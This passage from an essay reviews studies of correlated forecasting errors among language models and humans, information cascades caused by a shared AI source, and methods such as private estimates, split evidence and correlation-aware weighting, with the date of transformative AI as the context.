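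Even unrelated forecasts can have highly correlated errors. Suppose events happen half the time, and two models each answer 40% or 60% at random. Their errors will have a correlation of about 0.96, because the outcome accounts for most of each error. A high correlation therefore shows that averaging the models achieves little, but it doesn't show that they share a misconception.

Two other studies use questions with fixed answers rather than predictions of the future. Fortuna and Bertalanič collected 2.5 million rough numerical estimates from 15 fairly small models. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had small models bet on which of two answers was true. Their questions concerned common misconceptions, which may have raised the correlations.

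| Study | Group | Correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiro | 3 models from different companies | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | 30 answers from the same model | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | 30 answers from different models | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| Begin and colleagues | 10 copies of one model | 0.70 | 1.4 |
| Begin and colleagues | 10 agents from different model families | 0.40 | 2.2 |

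Using different models helps more than using more copies of one. When Begin and colleagues increased the number of copies from 5 to 40, the effective number stayed between 1.4 and 1.5. They traced part of the similarity to a late stage of training that steers models towards the answers people prefer. In one family of models, this stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80.

Discussion made the models agree without making them much more accurate. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiment, three rounds of debate reduced the spread of answers within a team by 93% but hardly changed the errors its members shared. Models that revised their answers without seeing anyone else's improved at least as much.

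Most of these models are older or much smaller than the best ones now available, but newer models won't necessarily be more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors were more similar among more accurate models, and among models from the same developer. None of these studies included a question about the date of transformative AI. Models have presumably learned about that question from the same essays and reports that human forecasters read, so their agreement with a human consensus would add little weight to that consensus.

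Spiro also tested whether models had begun to influence people. On 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT, human forecasts moved towards the models' answers. But this shift was no longer statistically significant once Spiro controlled for people's movement towards the eventual outcome. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an influence as large as the one it estimated, so it can't rule one out.

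### When many people consult the same AI

People who consult the same AI model would share its errors even if different AI models had no errors in common. *AI in Information Cascades* (Wang, 2026) adds this possibility to the standard cascade model, in which people choose in turn between two actions. Some people see the same AI signal, while the rest each have an independent signal. Everyone sees earlier choices, but not who used the AI.

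The shared signal makes runs of identical choices more likely, because several people may be repeating it. Wang calls this "echo-herding". But later people know this and give such runs less weight, which is the "echo-discount".

A simplified example shows how a shared source can make agreement more common but less reliable. Two people say whether they expect transformative AI by 2040. Yes and no are equally likely to be correct, and each person repeats a signal that is right 70% of the time. If their signals are independent, they agree 58% of the time and are right in 84% of those cases. If each person independently has a 50% chance of having taken their signal from the same AI, they agree 69% of the time and are right in 79% of those cases.

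In Wang's full model, the result depends on how good the AI is compared with people's own signals.

- If the AI is less accurate, its users start following the crowd before anyone else does, so their choices never reveal what it told them. When more than half of people use it, the group becomes more likely to settle on the wrong answer. When few do, the discount can outweigh the herding and make the group more accurate, though this depends on how people choose when they are indifferent.
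- If the AI is much more accurate, its signal eventually comes out and decides the matter. With independent signals that are right 70% of the time, this happens once the AI is right more than about 84.5% of the time. The group is then wrong exactly as often as the AI, however few people use it.
- Between these levels, a more accurate AI can make the group less accurate. In one of Wang's examples, passing certain thresholds raises the chance of a wrong outcome by three or four percentage points.

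People in the model know how common AI use is and how accurate the AI is, so they can discount a run of identical choices by the right amount. Real forecasters would have to guess both, but they can publish exact dates and probabilities, which makes cascades less likely. The mathematics would be the same if the shared source were a famous report rather than an AI, so the model also applies to forecasters who never consult a chatbot.

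### Remedies

Collecting private estimates before any discussion has the best evidence behind it, mainly from the field experiment with earnings forecasts on Estimize. But this prevents only imitation. In the earlier breakdown of errors, copying caused a tenth of the variance, so even preventing all of it would achieve little.

According to *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a review of research on AI forecasters, giving each forecaster a separate part of the evidence avoided herding and led to more substantial revisions than giving them all the same material. Discussion also improved accuracy when the models were different, but not when they were copies of one model. It is unclear whether splitting the evidence would work with human experts on AI, since most of them have already read the main reports.

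Forecasters can also state their own view separately from the one they hold after deferring to others. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* suggests wordings for this, including one for people who adopt Cotra's dates and one for people who don't know whom to trust.

Suppose the public consensus is 2040, and ten people's own analyses all point to 2030. If each person gives the two dates equal weight and reports only the result, they all report 2035. If all eleven dates are independent and equally reliable, the best estimate is about 2031, but only someone who sees the ten separate analyses can work that out. No experiment seems to have tested whether reporting these analyses separately improves forecasts of AI. Doing so also requires people to know where their views came from, and some respondents to the 2022 survey on deference may not have known.

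Tracing sources partly avoids that problem, because it involves asking people what they have read and used. If 60 of 100 forecasters rely on the same estimate of how fast AI is improving, an organiser can ask what each would predict if that estimate were halved, to see how much of the consensus depends on it. Broomell and Budescu's result supports looking for shared evidence as well as for influential people. But no one has directly tested this remedy either, and sources can overlap in ways nobody notices.

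Statistical methods can allow for correlated errors when there are enough past results. Douven asked 15 models about 254 questions from a prediction market and used the older questions to learn how much weight to give each model. On 94 newer questions, the learned weights gave an average squared error of 0.241, compared with 0.313 for a simple average. They gave more weight to models with unusual errors than to accurate models. Answering 50% to every question would have given an error of 0.25, so even the best method did only slightly better than that.

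Aitchison and colleagues similarly found that adding a less correlated model can help more than adding a slightly better one. Grok 4 ranked third in accuracy among their five models, but removing it from the best combination hurt performance more than removing any other model. They chose and scored the combinations on the same 113 questions, though, which tends to make the best one look better than it is.

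With few past results, estimating every correlation can make a combined forecast less accurate. When Clemen and Winkler fitted weights to the correlations among the four economic models, the combination usually had a larger squared error than a simple average, which reduced the error by 17.6% on average. In one extreme case, the four models predicted growth of between 3.3% and 8.5%, the fitted combination predicted −9.0%, and actual growth was 6.8%. *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* proposes a compromise that uses a single correlation for all the experts, and reports that it beat other methods on economic and experimental forecasts.

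Transformative AI has no past results, and there is little basis for saying which forecasters are better or more independent. If they all seem equally accurate and equally correlated, the best weights are equal. Allowing for correlation then does not change the consensus date, but in the example of 100 forecasters it raises the date's typical error from one year to almost eight.
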